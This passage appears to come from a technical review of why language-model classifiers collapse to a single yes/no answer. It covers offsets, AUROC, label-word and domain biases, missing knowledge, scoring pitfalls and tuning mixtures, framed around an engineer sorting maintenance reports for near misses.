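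A model's scores can also rank the two classes in reverse. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models and their tuned versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two classes well, but the models' log-odds often ranked human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts (an AUROC below 0.5). A shared offset can't cause this, because it moves every score by the same amount without changing their order.

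Laubrock also ran a pilot test with four commercial models, which shows that models can give similar answers but rank the inputs differently. Under every prompt, each model labeled at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI. The models also rated their confidence, and these ratings gave an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini, depending on the prompt, but 0.69 to 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's ratings therefore helped distinguish AI-written messages from human-written ones, even though it rarely answered "AI". GPT-5.4-mini's ratings tended to rank AI-written messages as less likely to be AI than human-written ones.

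Swapping the model's answers because its AUROC is 0.25 would be risky, since answers can be inverted on one kind of text but not on another. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a model's training data, the model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on chat messages. A swap that works for crane reports might likewise fail for electrical ones.

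### Guo and Yuan's test of label words

Guo and Yuan studied collapse over far more combinations of label words and prompts. Of their five models, only Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Instruct are instruction-tuned. The other three are Qwen3.5-9B-Base and the diffusion models LLaDA-8B-Base and iLLaDA-8B-Base.

Each prompt listed film reviews or safety-related sentences, with "Answer:" and a label word after each, and ended with a new sentence and "Answer:". The prompts contained no question or instruction. Guo and Yuan kept the sentences but replaced the label words, so that "wet" and "dry" could stand for favourable and unfavourable reviews. They combined the 20 word pairs with up to 30 examples in four different orders. For each combination they recorded the written answers and the log-odds, and they graded the results as follows.

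| Grade | Share of answers with the positive label word | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard collapse | At most 5% or at least 95%, in every condition tested for that model and word pair | At most 55% |
| Collapse | At most 20% or at least 80% | At most 60% |
| Drift | At least 15 points away from 50% | At least 70% |
| Healthy | Within 15 points of 50% | At least 85% |

These grades apply only to balanced test sets, so the engineer can use them on the sample of 60 reports but not on the full collection.

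The pair "strong" and "weak" worked for all five models, including Llama-3 and Qwen3.5, the two that collapsed with "yes" and "no".

#### Log-odds beyond 3 as a warning

Guo and Yuan then tested whether the log-odds could predict a collapse in the written answers. They flagged a condition when its log-odds were above 3 or below −3. At 3, "yes" is about 20 times as probable as "no". Across 1,502 conditions, 92.5% of the flagged conditions had collapsed (precision), and they had flagged 84.7% of all collapsed conditions (recall). When they varied the threshold between 2 and 5 and loosened or tightened the definition of collapse, precision ranged from 77% to 99% and recall from 52% to 95%.

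In this test, a condition counted as collapsed if one label made up at least 80% of the answers, whatever the accuracy. This criterion detects a large offset but does not show whether any signal about the input remains. Both sets of ten scores average 3.45, so both would count as collapsed. However, in Guo and Yuan's data, subtracting the average log-odds restored accuracy in 36 of 45 collapsed conditions with eight examples. The other nine had no information about the input left.

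Nearly all of these conditions had examples in the prompt. Guo and Yuan excluded 47 of the 50 conditions without examples because at least 98% of the outputs in each contained neither label word. This is to be expected, since a sentence followed by "Answer:" doesn't specify the label words. The engineer's prompt states the question and the permitted answers, so the threshold of 3 is a sensible first check, but its precision and recall could be quite different there.

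#### Where in the network the preference appears

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers and normally predicts from the last one's output. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would favour at that point. Guo and Yuan applied it to Llama-3, iLLaDA and LLaDA-Base, with eight examples and ten word pairs.

In Llama-3 and iLLaDA, the log-odds stayed near zero through the middle of the network, and the preference emerged only in the last few of 32 layers. In LLaDA-Base, the timing varied by word pair. For four pairs, including "circle" and "square" and "true" and "false", the preference was already large before the first layer, in the vectors that represent the words. For other pairs, it emerged late. The lens shows where a preference becomes visible, but not what causes it.

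Villuri and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3-0.6B. Their probes detected little information about the correct answer in the first four layers and nearly all of it by layer 16. The studies used different models and tasks, but the results fit the idea that a network can distinguish the inputs in its middle layers before a preference for one answer overrides that distinction near the output.

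#### Predicting which label wins

The label prior predicted fairly well which word a model would collapse to. Guo and Yuan measured it by removing the examples and reading the log-odds after the sentence and "Answer:". The prior favored the word the model later collapsed to in 33 of 45 cases (73%), where guessing would match about half. When they removed the sentence too, leaving only "Answer:", it matched in 28 of 37 cases. Strong preferences were more reliable, with 24 of 29 cases matching when the log-odds without examples were beyond 1 in either direction.

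Word frequency in ordinary text did not help predict which answer a model would collapse to. The more common word was the answer in 7 of the 14 collapses where one word was at least two and a half times as frequent as the other.

Examples in the prompt could override the prior. Without examples, Llama-3 leaned toward "wet" with log-odds of about 2, but with them it collapsed to "dry". The order of the examples mattered too. With "ancient" and "modern" as labels, three models collapsed to "ancient" when favourable and unfavourable reviews alternated, but all five collapsed to "modern" when the favourable ones came first. The prior mattered less when there were more labels. With four labels, 33% of collapses were to the label the model initially favoured, compared with 25% by chance.

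### Whether yes/no answers measure what a model knows

Linguists have debated a similar question about grammar. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) showed three OpenAI models 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked ten times about each one, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models answered "yes" 74.7% of the time and were right 57.2% of the time. The most biased model, text-davinci-003, answered "yes" 89.1% of the time. Together with its accuracy of 55.6%, this implies that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack human speakers' ability to tell possible from impossible language.

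In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied that the question also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. Instead of asking it, they wrote a counterpart to each sentence that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, and checked whether the models gave the grammatical version a higher probability. The models did so nearly every time, except on sentences with one clause nested inside another, which people also got wrong more than half the time.

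In their reply, Hu and colleagues also pointed out that people in the original study had to press C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could answer freely. When they gave the models the same instructions, the bias disappeared for all but the oldest model they tried. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then did better than people by the original study's scoring. But text-davinci-003 stayed near chance even without its bias, so its answers still did not show that it could tell the inputs apart.

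Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this approach applies different standards to people and models. A person can judge a sentence without seeing its counterpart. The critics argue that if a model's probabilities reflect grammar, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why a single probability cut-off may not separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. A sentence's probability depends on how likely its message is as well as on its grammar. GPT-2, an early language model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people rarely mention more than one moon. Comparing two sentences with the same message removes the message's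 effect. In tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, probability was poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they were not compared in pairs, as the theory predicts.

The argument justifies using paired comparisons to study knowledge of grammar, but it also limits what they can show about a classifier. Suppose three near misses score 6, 4 and 2, and versions of the same reports edited so that nobody was in danger score 5, 3 and 1. Each near miss scores higher than its edited version, but the AUROC over all nine combinations is only 0.67, and no cut-off separates the two groups. The engineer can use such pairs to check whether the model responds to the danger at all. To find out whether a single cut-off will work on 1,000 different reports, the engineer needs the AUROC on unpaired reports.

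#### Three methods compared

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared sentence probabilities with the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers to a question about each sentence. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) repeats the comparison with 17 newer instruction-tuned models and adds a third method, in which the model is given both sentences of a pair and picks the better one. The two sentences in each of the 282 pairs differ in emphasis. For example, after "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not.

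Sentence probabilities did better than chance for every model and were the best method for small ones. Choosing between two sentences worked poorly in small models but did better than sentence probabilities in some of the larger ones, reaching 95.3% for Gemma 4 31B. Yes/no questions were generally the weakest method, and their results were close to chance when Pasternak marked the emphasis with random symbols instead of capitals or bold type.

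A bias toward "yes" can't explain this weakness. Pasternak counted a pair as correct when

log P("Yes" | good) + log P("No" | bad) > log P("Yes" | bad) + log P("No" | good)

which is the same as requiring the good sentence to have the higher log-odds. Any offset that the two sentences share cancels out. The yes/no questions must have drawn out less of the signal, perhaps because a model that sees one sentence at a time has no clear standard to judge it by. Pasternak also allows that better prompts might have helped.

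These results show that yes/no answers can greatly understate what a model has learned, so giving every input the same answer doesn't prove that the model can't tell the inputs apart. But the engineer wants the model to apply a stated criterion to one report at a time, and knowledge that doesn't affect that judgement is of little use. Sentence probabilities can't replace the judgement, because the probability of a report's text doesn't indicate whether the report describes a near miss. The engineer can, however, ask the model to choose between two reports, and these choices can also provide scores when the log-odds are unavailable.

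### Errors in reading the scores

Before interpreting an AUROC, the engineer should check that the scores measure the intended answers. Laubrock added up the probabilities of each answer's spellings and averaged the log-odds over both orders of the options. To limit forced reads, Laubrock also excluded conditions from the main comparisons if the two answers together had less than 30% of the probability.

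The first token can't always distinguish labels that are more than one token long. "Very positive" and "very negative", for example, begin with the same token. Scoring whole labels tends to put longer ones at a disadvantage, because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) proposes scoring only the tokens at which the permitted labels diverge. This worked about as well as scoring the full labels and took 88% to 96% fewer steps on the three datasets with the most labels.

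They also tried replacing the labels with single-token identifiers such as letters. The scores remained about as informative, but accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points on average. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) found that it mattered a lot whether A or B stood for "true", especially in Mistral and Llama models, and chose the assignment at random for each item. This balances the preference for one letter over a dataset, but it raises some items' scores and lowers others', which can add noise to the ranking. Asking about each report with both assignments and averaging the two log-odds is better for ranking.

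In one of the collapses Guo and Yuan report, LLaDA-Base wrote "ancient" 200 times, but a script that checked only the first token of each written answer recognised none of them and so missed the collapse completely. A script that searches for "near miss" will also find it inside "not a near miss", so it should look for the longest label first. In Villuri and colleagues' logic test, 113 of Qwen3-8B's 1,200 written answers contained neither "YES" nor "NO". The model's accuracy was 84.8% on written answers and 94.3% when it had to choose between the two words.

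### Scores without token probabilities

Some providers return only the text of an answer. The engineer can still get a score by repeating the question, asking for a rating, or having the model compare reports.

Repeating the question works only if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The score is then the share of "yes" answers. When the offset is large, this share is nearly always 100%. In the upper row of the ten-score example, the average log-odds are 4.2 for near misses and 2.7 for other reports. A report at 4.2 would get ten "yes" answers out of ten 86% of the time, and one at 2.7 would do so 52% of the time. Most comparisons would end in a tie or depend on a single answer.

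The *temperature* setting controls this randomness. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, which raises those figures to over 99% and about 96%. Across 168,000 trials in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that changing the temperature affected both sensitivity and the criterion, so the engineer should compare prompts at the same temperature. A majority vote does not remove an offset. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's most frequent answer to a sentence, accuracy rose for grammatical sentences and fell for ungrammatical ones.

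Cook and Song compared confidence scores obtained with and without token probabilities for eleven open models on five datasets. Scores from token probabilities had average AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, while repeated sampling and stated confidence had average AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66. Their AUROC measures whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which is normally different from measuring whether near misses score higher than other reports. For a model that always answers "yes", the two measures are the same because its correct answers are exactly the true "yes" items.

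Ratings need only one answer per report, and Laubrock's pilot shows that they can reveal differences the model detects between inputs even when its yes/no answers are nearly constant. The engineer could ask the model how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that each report describes a near miss, and calculate the AUROC from the ratings. If the model gives 85 to almost every report, most pairs of reports will tie and the AUROC will be close to 0.5, even if finer scores would have shown a difference.

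#### Tournaments between inputs

Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, turn classification into a contest. The model sees two items and chooses the one that fits the description better. Each item has an Elo rating, the system used for chess players, which starts at about 1,000 and changes after every comparison:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

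new rating of A = old rating of A + 32 × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If both reports start at 1,000, the expected result is 0.5, and the winner gains 16 points. A report rated 1,100 has an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1,000, so it gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it loses. After enough rounds, the ratings rank the whole collection, and the engineer can use them as scores to calculate an AUROC.

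Yoon and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o mini on sets of grammaticality judgements and claims from clinical trials. Judging from its precision, recall and accuracy, Llama's ordinary answer must have been "TRUE" for about 76% of the trial claims, when only about 26% were true. In the tournament it reached an AUROC of 0.85 on these claims, so it could rank them much better than its ordinary answers suggested. The other three combinations of model and dataset reached 0.83 to 0.93.

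These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best round of each tournament. Yoon and colleagues did not compare the method with token probabilities. Pairing items at random worked about as well as more elaborate schedules. The results levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds, or 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons for 1,000 reports at 500 comparisons per round.

The engineer can test for a signal using only the 60 labelled reports. Each question can pair one near miss with one other report, and the share of pairs in which the model picks the near miss estimates the AUROC without any ratings. There are 900 pairs, and a random 200 would be enough for a rough estimate. The engineer should present each pair in both orders, in case the model tends to pick the first report. A high share shows that the model can distinguish near misses from other reports when it can compare them. As in Pasternak's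 test, the same model may do worse when given one report at a time.

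## Finding why the model prefers one answer

Suppose the labelled sample shows that the engineer's model ranks near misses above other reports but answers "no" to every report because its log-odds are offset by −3. The offset could come from the answer words, the vocabulary of maintenance reports, a gap in the model's knowledge or how its developers tuned it. Each cause needs a different remedy, and several can act at once, so the engineer should test for them before changing anything.

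### The answer words and the vocabulary of the reports

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described *common-token bias*, a tendency to choose answer words that are common in the model's pretraining text. It also found biases toward the label that appears most often or most recently among a prompt's examples, as *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* notes. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so of these three biases, only common-token bias applies to it.

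Word frequency alone doesn't reliably predict which answer a model will prefer. In Guo and Yuan's comparison, the more common word was the preferred answer in only half of the collapses. Measuring the preference is more reliable. Zhao and colleagues did this by replacing the text with a content-free input, such as "N/A", and recording the probability of each answer.

Words typical of a subject area can also bias the model toward one label, whatever the text as a whole means, adding to any preference it already has for one answer word. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei et al., 2023) calls this *domain-label bias*. Maintenance reports, for example, are full of words such as "inspected" and "replaced", which suggest routine work. In accident investigations, words such as "fell" and "struck" might bias the model toward the opposite label.

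The content-free test has a flaw for the near-miss question. "N/A" does not describe a near miss, so "no" is a correct answer and doesn't reveal a bias. The engineer can get around this by asking the two opposite questions from the contradiction test, whether the text belongs in the "near miss" file and whether it belongs in the "other" file. If L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds of "yes" for those two questions, then

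pull toward the word "yes" = (L₁ + L₂) / 2

pull toward the class "near miss" = (L₁ − L₂) / 2

A preference for the word "no" lowers both log-odds, L₁ and L₂, and a preference for the class "other" lowers L₁ but raises L₂. The table gives invented results for three kinds of text, averaged over both orders of the options.

| Text in place of the report | L₁ | L₂ | Pull toward "yes" | Pull toward "near miss" |
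|---|---|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | −2.4 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Fifty random words from the whole collection | −3.6 | −0.6 | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| Real reports (average) | −3.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The preference for the word "no" accounts for 2 of the 3 points of offset. If it is the same for every report, removing it would raise the score for the falling hook report from −0.7 to +1.3 and the score for the light bulb report from −3.8 to −1.8, so the model would classify both correctly. Random words shift the score further toward "other" than "N/A" does, which suggests that vocabulary affects the score. The shift of −1.0 for real reports isn't necessarily a bias, because 90% of them belong in the "other" file.

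In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) provide evidence that a content-free input sometimes captures nearly all of a model's preference for one answer and sometimes misses most of it. They tested 12 open models on balanced sets of yes/no questions, with two solved examples in each prompt, and found a moderate lean toward "no". For Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning, the yes rate was 20.3 percentage points away from 50% on arithmetic and 30.5 points on everyday reasoning. Removing the preference measured with content-free inputs reduced these distances to 2.1 and 2.5 points.

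bAbI is a set of very short stories with questions such as whether Julie is in the bedroom. The yes rate on it started 41.0 points from 50%, and the same correction reduced the gap to 28.7 points. Removing the average preference measured on 100 of the actual questions reduced it to 0.9 points. Something about the questions themselves must have contributed to the preference for one answer. It may be their vocabulary, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of vocabulary from that of the questions' form.

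#### Agreement without the word "yes"

In a yes/no question, "yes" is both a word and a way of agreeing with what the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the two in ten commercial models by replacing "yes" and "no" with letters and other neutral labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning favored the word "no" (−0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1) and, less strongly, the last option (−0.21). With letters as labels, it had no clear preference for agreeing or disagreeing.

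GPT-5.6-Luna showed the reverse. With yes/no questions and no reasoning, its total pull was only −0.08, with an interval that included zero. With the letters A and B, its pull toward agreeing was +0.42, and the preference persisted with every other set of labels Huang tried. A pull toward the word "no" might cancel the pull toward agreement in ordinary yes/no questions, though the experiment doesn't establish this. An engineer who switched Luna from "yes" and "no" to letters could therefore introduce a bias that wasn't visible before.

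### Probability split among synonyms

"No" can beat "yes" even if the model favours an affirmative answer overall, because several affirmative wordings split the probability. Holtzman and colleagues (2021) named this effect *surface form competition*. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20, "correct" 0.15, "indeed" 0.10 and "no" 0.35. Comparing only "yes" and "no" gives log-odds of ln(0.20/0.35), or about −0.6. Adding the probabilities of all three affirmative words gives ln(0.45/0.35), or about +0.3, which reverses the answer.

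The engineer can test for competition between words with the same meaning by looking at the most probable first tokens of the answer. For the falling hook, "yes" had a probability of 0.30, "no" had 0.60 and all other tokens together had 0.10. Even if all those other tokens meant "yes", the total for "yes" would be 0.40, still below "no", so competition can't explain that answer. Competition is also less likely when the prompt lists the permitted words, as the engineer's does.

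Instruction tuning may also reduce the effect of Holtzman's correction. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) used the correction on untuned models, dividing each answer's probability by its probability after the bare prompt "Answer:". In small trials on tuned models, it hardly changed the results.

Scoring can cause a related problem. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) argues that results on POPE, the yes/no test about objects in photographs, depend on which "yes" and "no" tokens the scorer counts. The engineer should therefore recompute the offset with all common spellings of both words before looking for a deeper cause.

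### Missing knowledge

A model may also answer "no" because it lacks the information to answer "yes". In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) tested this with four instruction-tuned models and seven sets of factual questions. They first checked whether each model could answer each question when it reasoned step by step and could say that it didn't know.

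For questions that already had a yes/no answer, the researchers gave the model three options: a statement, its negation and "I don't know". They shuffled the options three times and kept only the questions on which the model's choice never changed. For questions with short answers, they asked the model for the answer directly and used GPT-4o to compare it with the correct one. This sorted each model's questions into those it answered correctly, answered wrongly or could not answer.

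The researchers then put every question in two formats. One asked for "yes" or "no", and the other offered two statements with the same meanings. For example, the model could answer "yes" or "no" to whether restaurants associate meatballs with the wrong country, or choose between a statement that they do and a statement that they don't. If a model's lean toward "no" came from doubt about the claim, it should also lean toward the negative statement in the second format. If the lean appears only in the yes/no format, it comes from a preference for the word "no".

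Song and colleagues measured a model's preference for one answer as its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "no" minus its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes". This gap is 100 points for a model that always answers "no". The table gives the average gap over the seven datasets, and its last column gives the multiple-choice result for the unanswerable questions.

| Model | Yes/no, answered correctly | Yes/no, answered wrongly | Yes/no, could not answer | Multiple choice, could not answer |
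|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.9 | 30.8 | 63.8 | −15.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.5 | 56.4 | 83.0 | 26.4 |
| Mistral 7B | −15.0 | −6.1 | 5.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 6.6 | 27.1 | −15.6 |

In all four models, the gap was largest for questions the model could not answer. The paper's *negative bias score* is half the difference between the yes/no gap and the multiple-choice gap. For these questions, the paper's text reports a positive score in 85.7% of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, which would be 24, but its detailed results show 23, or 82%. Four of the five combinations without a positive score came from Mistral.

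One of these results is a nearly complete label collapse. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts, and Qwen could not answer about 1,580 of them. On the yes/no versions of those questions, its gap was 97.1 points, so it must have said "yes" to at most 3% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and "no" to at least 97% of the others. With multiple choice, the gap fell to 45.3 points. But Qwen's yes/no gap was 73.9 points even on the MuSiQue questions it could answer, so missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

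#### Adding facts, permission to abstain or reasoning

Sorting questions by whether a model can answer them also sorts them by difficulty, so the comparison doesn't prove that missing knowledge causes the preference for one answer. Song and colleagues then tested this more directly by putting passages with the relevant facts into the prompt. For questions the models could not answer without the passages, the gap fell from 63.8 to 16.6 points for Llama, from 83.0 to 41.1 for Qwen and from 27.1 to 15.0 for GPT-4o. Mistral's gap changed little.

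Qwen still preferred "no" when given the facts, with a gap of 41 points remaining. This matters to the engineer, whose prompt already includes the report.

Adding an option to answer "Unanswerable" also reduced the preference for one answer in most cases. The next table shows how often "Unanswerable" replaced an earlier yes/no answer. Where the paper separates questions by their correct answer, the table gives both figures as a range.

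| Model | "No" answers withdrawn, could not answer | "Yes" answers withdrawn, could not answer | Correct "no" answers withdrawn, answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78–79% | 43–67% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 30–46% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 37–41% | 14–16% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 55–62% | 34–44% | 7% |

The models evidently gave many of their original "no" answers in place of "I don't know". For GPT-4o, the option to say "I don't know" mostly affected questions it could not answer. On questions it could answer, Qwen also replaced more than half of its correct "no" answers with "I don't know", so its abstentions are weaker evidence of missing knowledge.

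Step-by-step reasoning raised the negative bias score for three of the four models in the could-not-answer group. But the score can rise because the multiple-choice gap falls, as happened with Qwen. Qwen's yes/no gap fell slightly, from 83.0 to 79.3 points, and Llama's fell from 63.8 to 54.1. The yes/no gap rose for GPT-4o, from 27.1 to 41.9 points, and for Mistral, from 5.5 to 33.2.

Reasoning can add false negatives, as one example from GPT-4o shows. Asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto, it correctly said "yes". When it reasoned first, it identified the author as Matt Cohen, noted that there was no widely available information about him attending, and answered "no". It treated a lack of evidence as evidence against the claim. A model reading an incident report could wrongly answer "no" for the same reason if the report doesn't state how close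 the worker was to the hook.

On moral dilemmas, by contrast, Huang found that reasoning weakened the lean toward "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test of ten commercial models, reasoning changed the biases but did not remove them. The dilemmas describe a situation in full, so fewer facts can be missing. The effect of reasoning may depend on whether the model lacks information or is only biased toward one word.

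The engineer can test for missing knowledge on the 30 labelled near misses. One version of the prompt should include the safety manual's definition, and a second should also state any relevant fact the report leaves out, such as the worker's distance from the hook. If the answers change only with the second version, the reports lack information needed for the decision. A third version can allow the answer "cannot tell". The engineer should also try this version on the 30 other reports, because a model that abstains equally often on both groups may favor the new option regardless of what the report says.

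### Attention to the word "no" in the prompt

The instruction "Answer yes or no" puts both label words in the prompt, where they can directly influence the answer. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, using models that had high precision but low recall on multi-step factual, mathematical and logical questions.

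As a language model processes a token, components called attention heads give numerical weights to earlier tokens, which determine how much each one contributes. For each head, Yu and colleagues compared the weights on "Yes" and "No" in the instruction:

score = sum over later tokens of (A_yes + A_no) × ln(A_no / A_yes)

Here A_yes and A_no are the weights that a later token gives to the two words. If they are 0.02 and 0.06, that token contributes 0.08 × ln 3, or about 0.09. A head scores high if it gives a lot of weight to the label words, and more of it to "No" than to "Yes".

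Across 1,500 questions, the total score of all heads correlated with the models' confidence in "no", with coefficients between 0.36 and 0.63 in the four open models. The 100 highest-scoring heads were 74% to 80% the same across different subject areas. These heads seem to favour the printed "No" regardless of the question, as one would expect of a general preference for that word.

A correlation doesn't show that these heads cause the answers. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the heads and reported a much smaller difference between precision and recall. But they trained only on questions whose correct answer was "yes", so the training could have made "yes" more likely even if attention wasn't the original cause.

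Measuring attention requires an open model and some programming. Anyone can run a rougher check by removing the printed options and asking, "In one word, does this report describe a near miss?" If the lean toward "no" weakens, the printed word may have contributed. The engineer should compare the total probability of all affirmative wordings with that of all negative wordings, because the model is more likely to use synonyms when no options are printed.

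### Base models and their tuned versions

The most direct way to see how instruction tuning changes a model's preferences is to compare the model before and after tuning. Bhatt and Ivanova tested both versions of every model. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the four yes/no datasets. The lean is how far the yes rate is from 50%, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Lean, base | Lean, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
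|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 20.3 | 15.9 | 74.2% | 78.8% |
| bAbI (short stories) | 41.0 | 13.1 | 59.0% | 86.6% |
| COMPS (properties of objects) | 18.5 | 3.6 | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| EWoK (everyday reasoning) | 30.5 | 12.2 | 65.9% | 75.0% |

Tuning reduced the lean on every dataset. The bAbI row also shows that the base model had a strong signal about the correct answer. It gave its rarer answer only 9% of the time, so it could reach 59% accuracy on a balanced set only if practically all of those rarer answers were correct. These prompts contained examples, so tuning might affect zero-shot answers differently.

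*Instructed to Bias* seems to show the opposite. Itzhak and colleagues compared base and tuned models on three biases known from human psychology. One is belief bias, in which people accept an invalid argument because its conclusion sounds true. For example, "all diamonds are gems" and "some gems are transparent" don't imply that some diamonds are transparent, but many people would accept the argument. On a scale where 0 means no bias, belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.03 in T5 to 0.39 in its tuned version, Flan-T5, and from 0.05 in Mistral to 0.31 in its tuned version.

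Their score is the difference between a model's choices with and without a feature that triggers the bias. A model that called every argument valid would score 0, because the feature would change nothing. The base models could therefore have scored low and still preferred one answer. In a test that asked models to choose between products, the untuned GPT-3 nearly always picked the last one listed, whatever its price and quality. Tuning increased the influence of the content, including content that should not have mattered.

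Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each other's tuning data as well as their own. They repeated every run with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases. Swapping the data tests whether the biases come from pretraining, in which case models built from the same base should have similar biases, or from the tuning data, in which case models tuned on the same data should.

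The models grouped more clearly by base model than by tuning data, which suggests that pretraining had more influence. On a measure where 1 means perfect separation between groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. Even the highest score shows weak separation, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

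None of the 32 biases was a preference for "yes" or "no". A habit such as beginning an answer with "no" may be easier to change through tuning than a tendency to judge arguments by their conclusions. Other training stages can also affect biases. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* describes work by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback made models less sensitive to wording changes that bias people but more sensitive to other changes.

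If the engineer's model has a published base version, the engineer can run the same 60 reports through both and compare the average log-odds and the AUROC. The base model needs a plain layout that ends in "Answer:", and the tuned model should get that layout too, so that the chat format can't cause a difference between them. If only the tuned version has a large offset, tuning probably added it. Comparing tuned models from different developers is less informative because their training usually differs in several ways, as it does for Kotte's Zephyr and Mistral.

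### Image-and-text models tuned on few "no" answers

The best evidence that a tuning mixture can cause label collapse comes from models that answer questions about images. On POPE, three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested answered "yes" at least 95% of the time. Liu, Lin and colleagues blamed mixtures with only positive instructions in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023). If every training question about a dog comes with a picture of a dog, a model can answer them all correctly without learning to say that there is no dog.

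They used GPT-4 to write 400,000 instructions for 16 kinds of task, including negative instructions that mentioned absent things, gave things the wrong attributes or contradicted known facts. They then retuned mPLUG-Owl, one of the models that had nearly always answered "yes", replacing part of its original training mixture with the new data. The table gives its accuracy on the three versions of POPE, which choose absent objects in different ways.

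| Absent objects | Original model, Li and colleagues | Original model, Liu and colleagues | Retuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 53% | 52% | 86% |
| Common in other photographs | 51% | 57% | 73% |
| Often found with objects in the photograph | 51% | 60% | 65% |

The two papers disagree about the original model on the harder versions, possibly because they read its answers differently. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* could not verify how answers were read for any of the published results it surveys. The large gain with random objects is clear in either case. On another test, the retuned model's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% when the correct answer was "no" and from 62% to 69% when it was "yes", so the model had not simply switched to saying "no".

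The new data was also more varied than the old, which could account for some of the gain. A second experiment addressed this by varying the ratio of positive to negative instructions. With two positives for every negative, accuracy was 95% on positive test items and below 60% on negative ones. With equal numbers, it was 92% on positive items and at least 80% on negative ones. With only negatives, accuracy on positive items fell to 10%, a near-collapse in the opposite direction.

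However, a lack of negative examples doesn't always make a model give the same answer every time. According to Liu and colleagues, none of the five models that Li and colleagues tested had hard negative instructions in its tuning data, yet MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP answered "yes" only 55% to 69% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the objects in the tuning data matter too. When models described objects that weren't in a picture, roughly half of those objects were among the ten most common in the image collection used to build most of the tuning data.

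There seems to be no comparable experiment on text-only models that varies only the share of "yes" and "no" answers in the mixture. Yu and colleagues came closest by fine-tuning on examples whose answer was always "yes", but they changed selected attention heads in a finished model. An unbalanced mixture is therefore a plausible cause of the engineer's thousand "no" answers, but the good evidence for this comes from a neighbouring field, and there is little from text classification.

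### From symptom to cause

Whether a model always answers "yes" or always answers "no" narrows down the possible causes. Missing knowledge mostly produced "no" in Song and colleagues' tests, so it is unlikely to explain a model that always answers "yes". An unbalanced training mixture should favour whichever answer was more common in it. A preference for a label word can favour either answer, but Guo and Yuan found that the log-odds without examples often predict which.

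How the lean varies between reports can also help distinguish a preference for a word from missing knowledge. A preference for a word should shift all the log-odds by a similar amount, including those for "N/A". Missing knowledge should lower them most for reports that leave out an important fact, so it can make the ranking of reports less accurate as well as shift the log-odds. Moving the cut-off would help with a constant shift but would do little for reports that leave out important facts.

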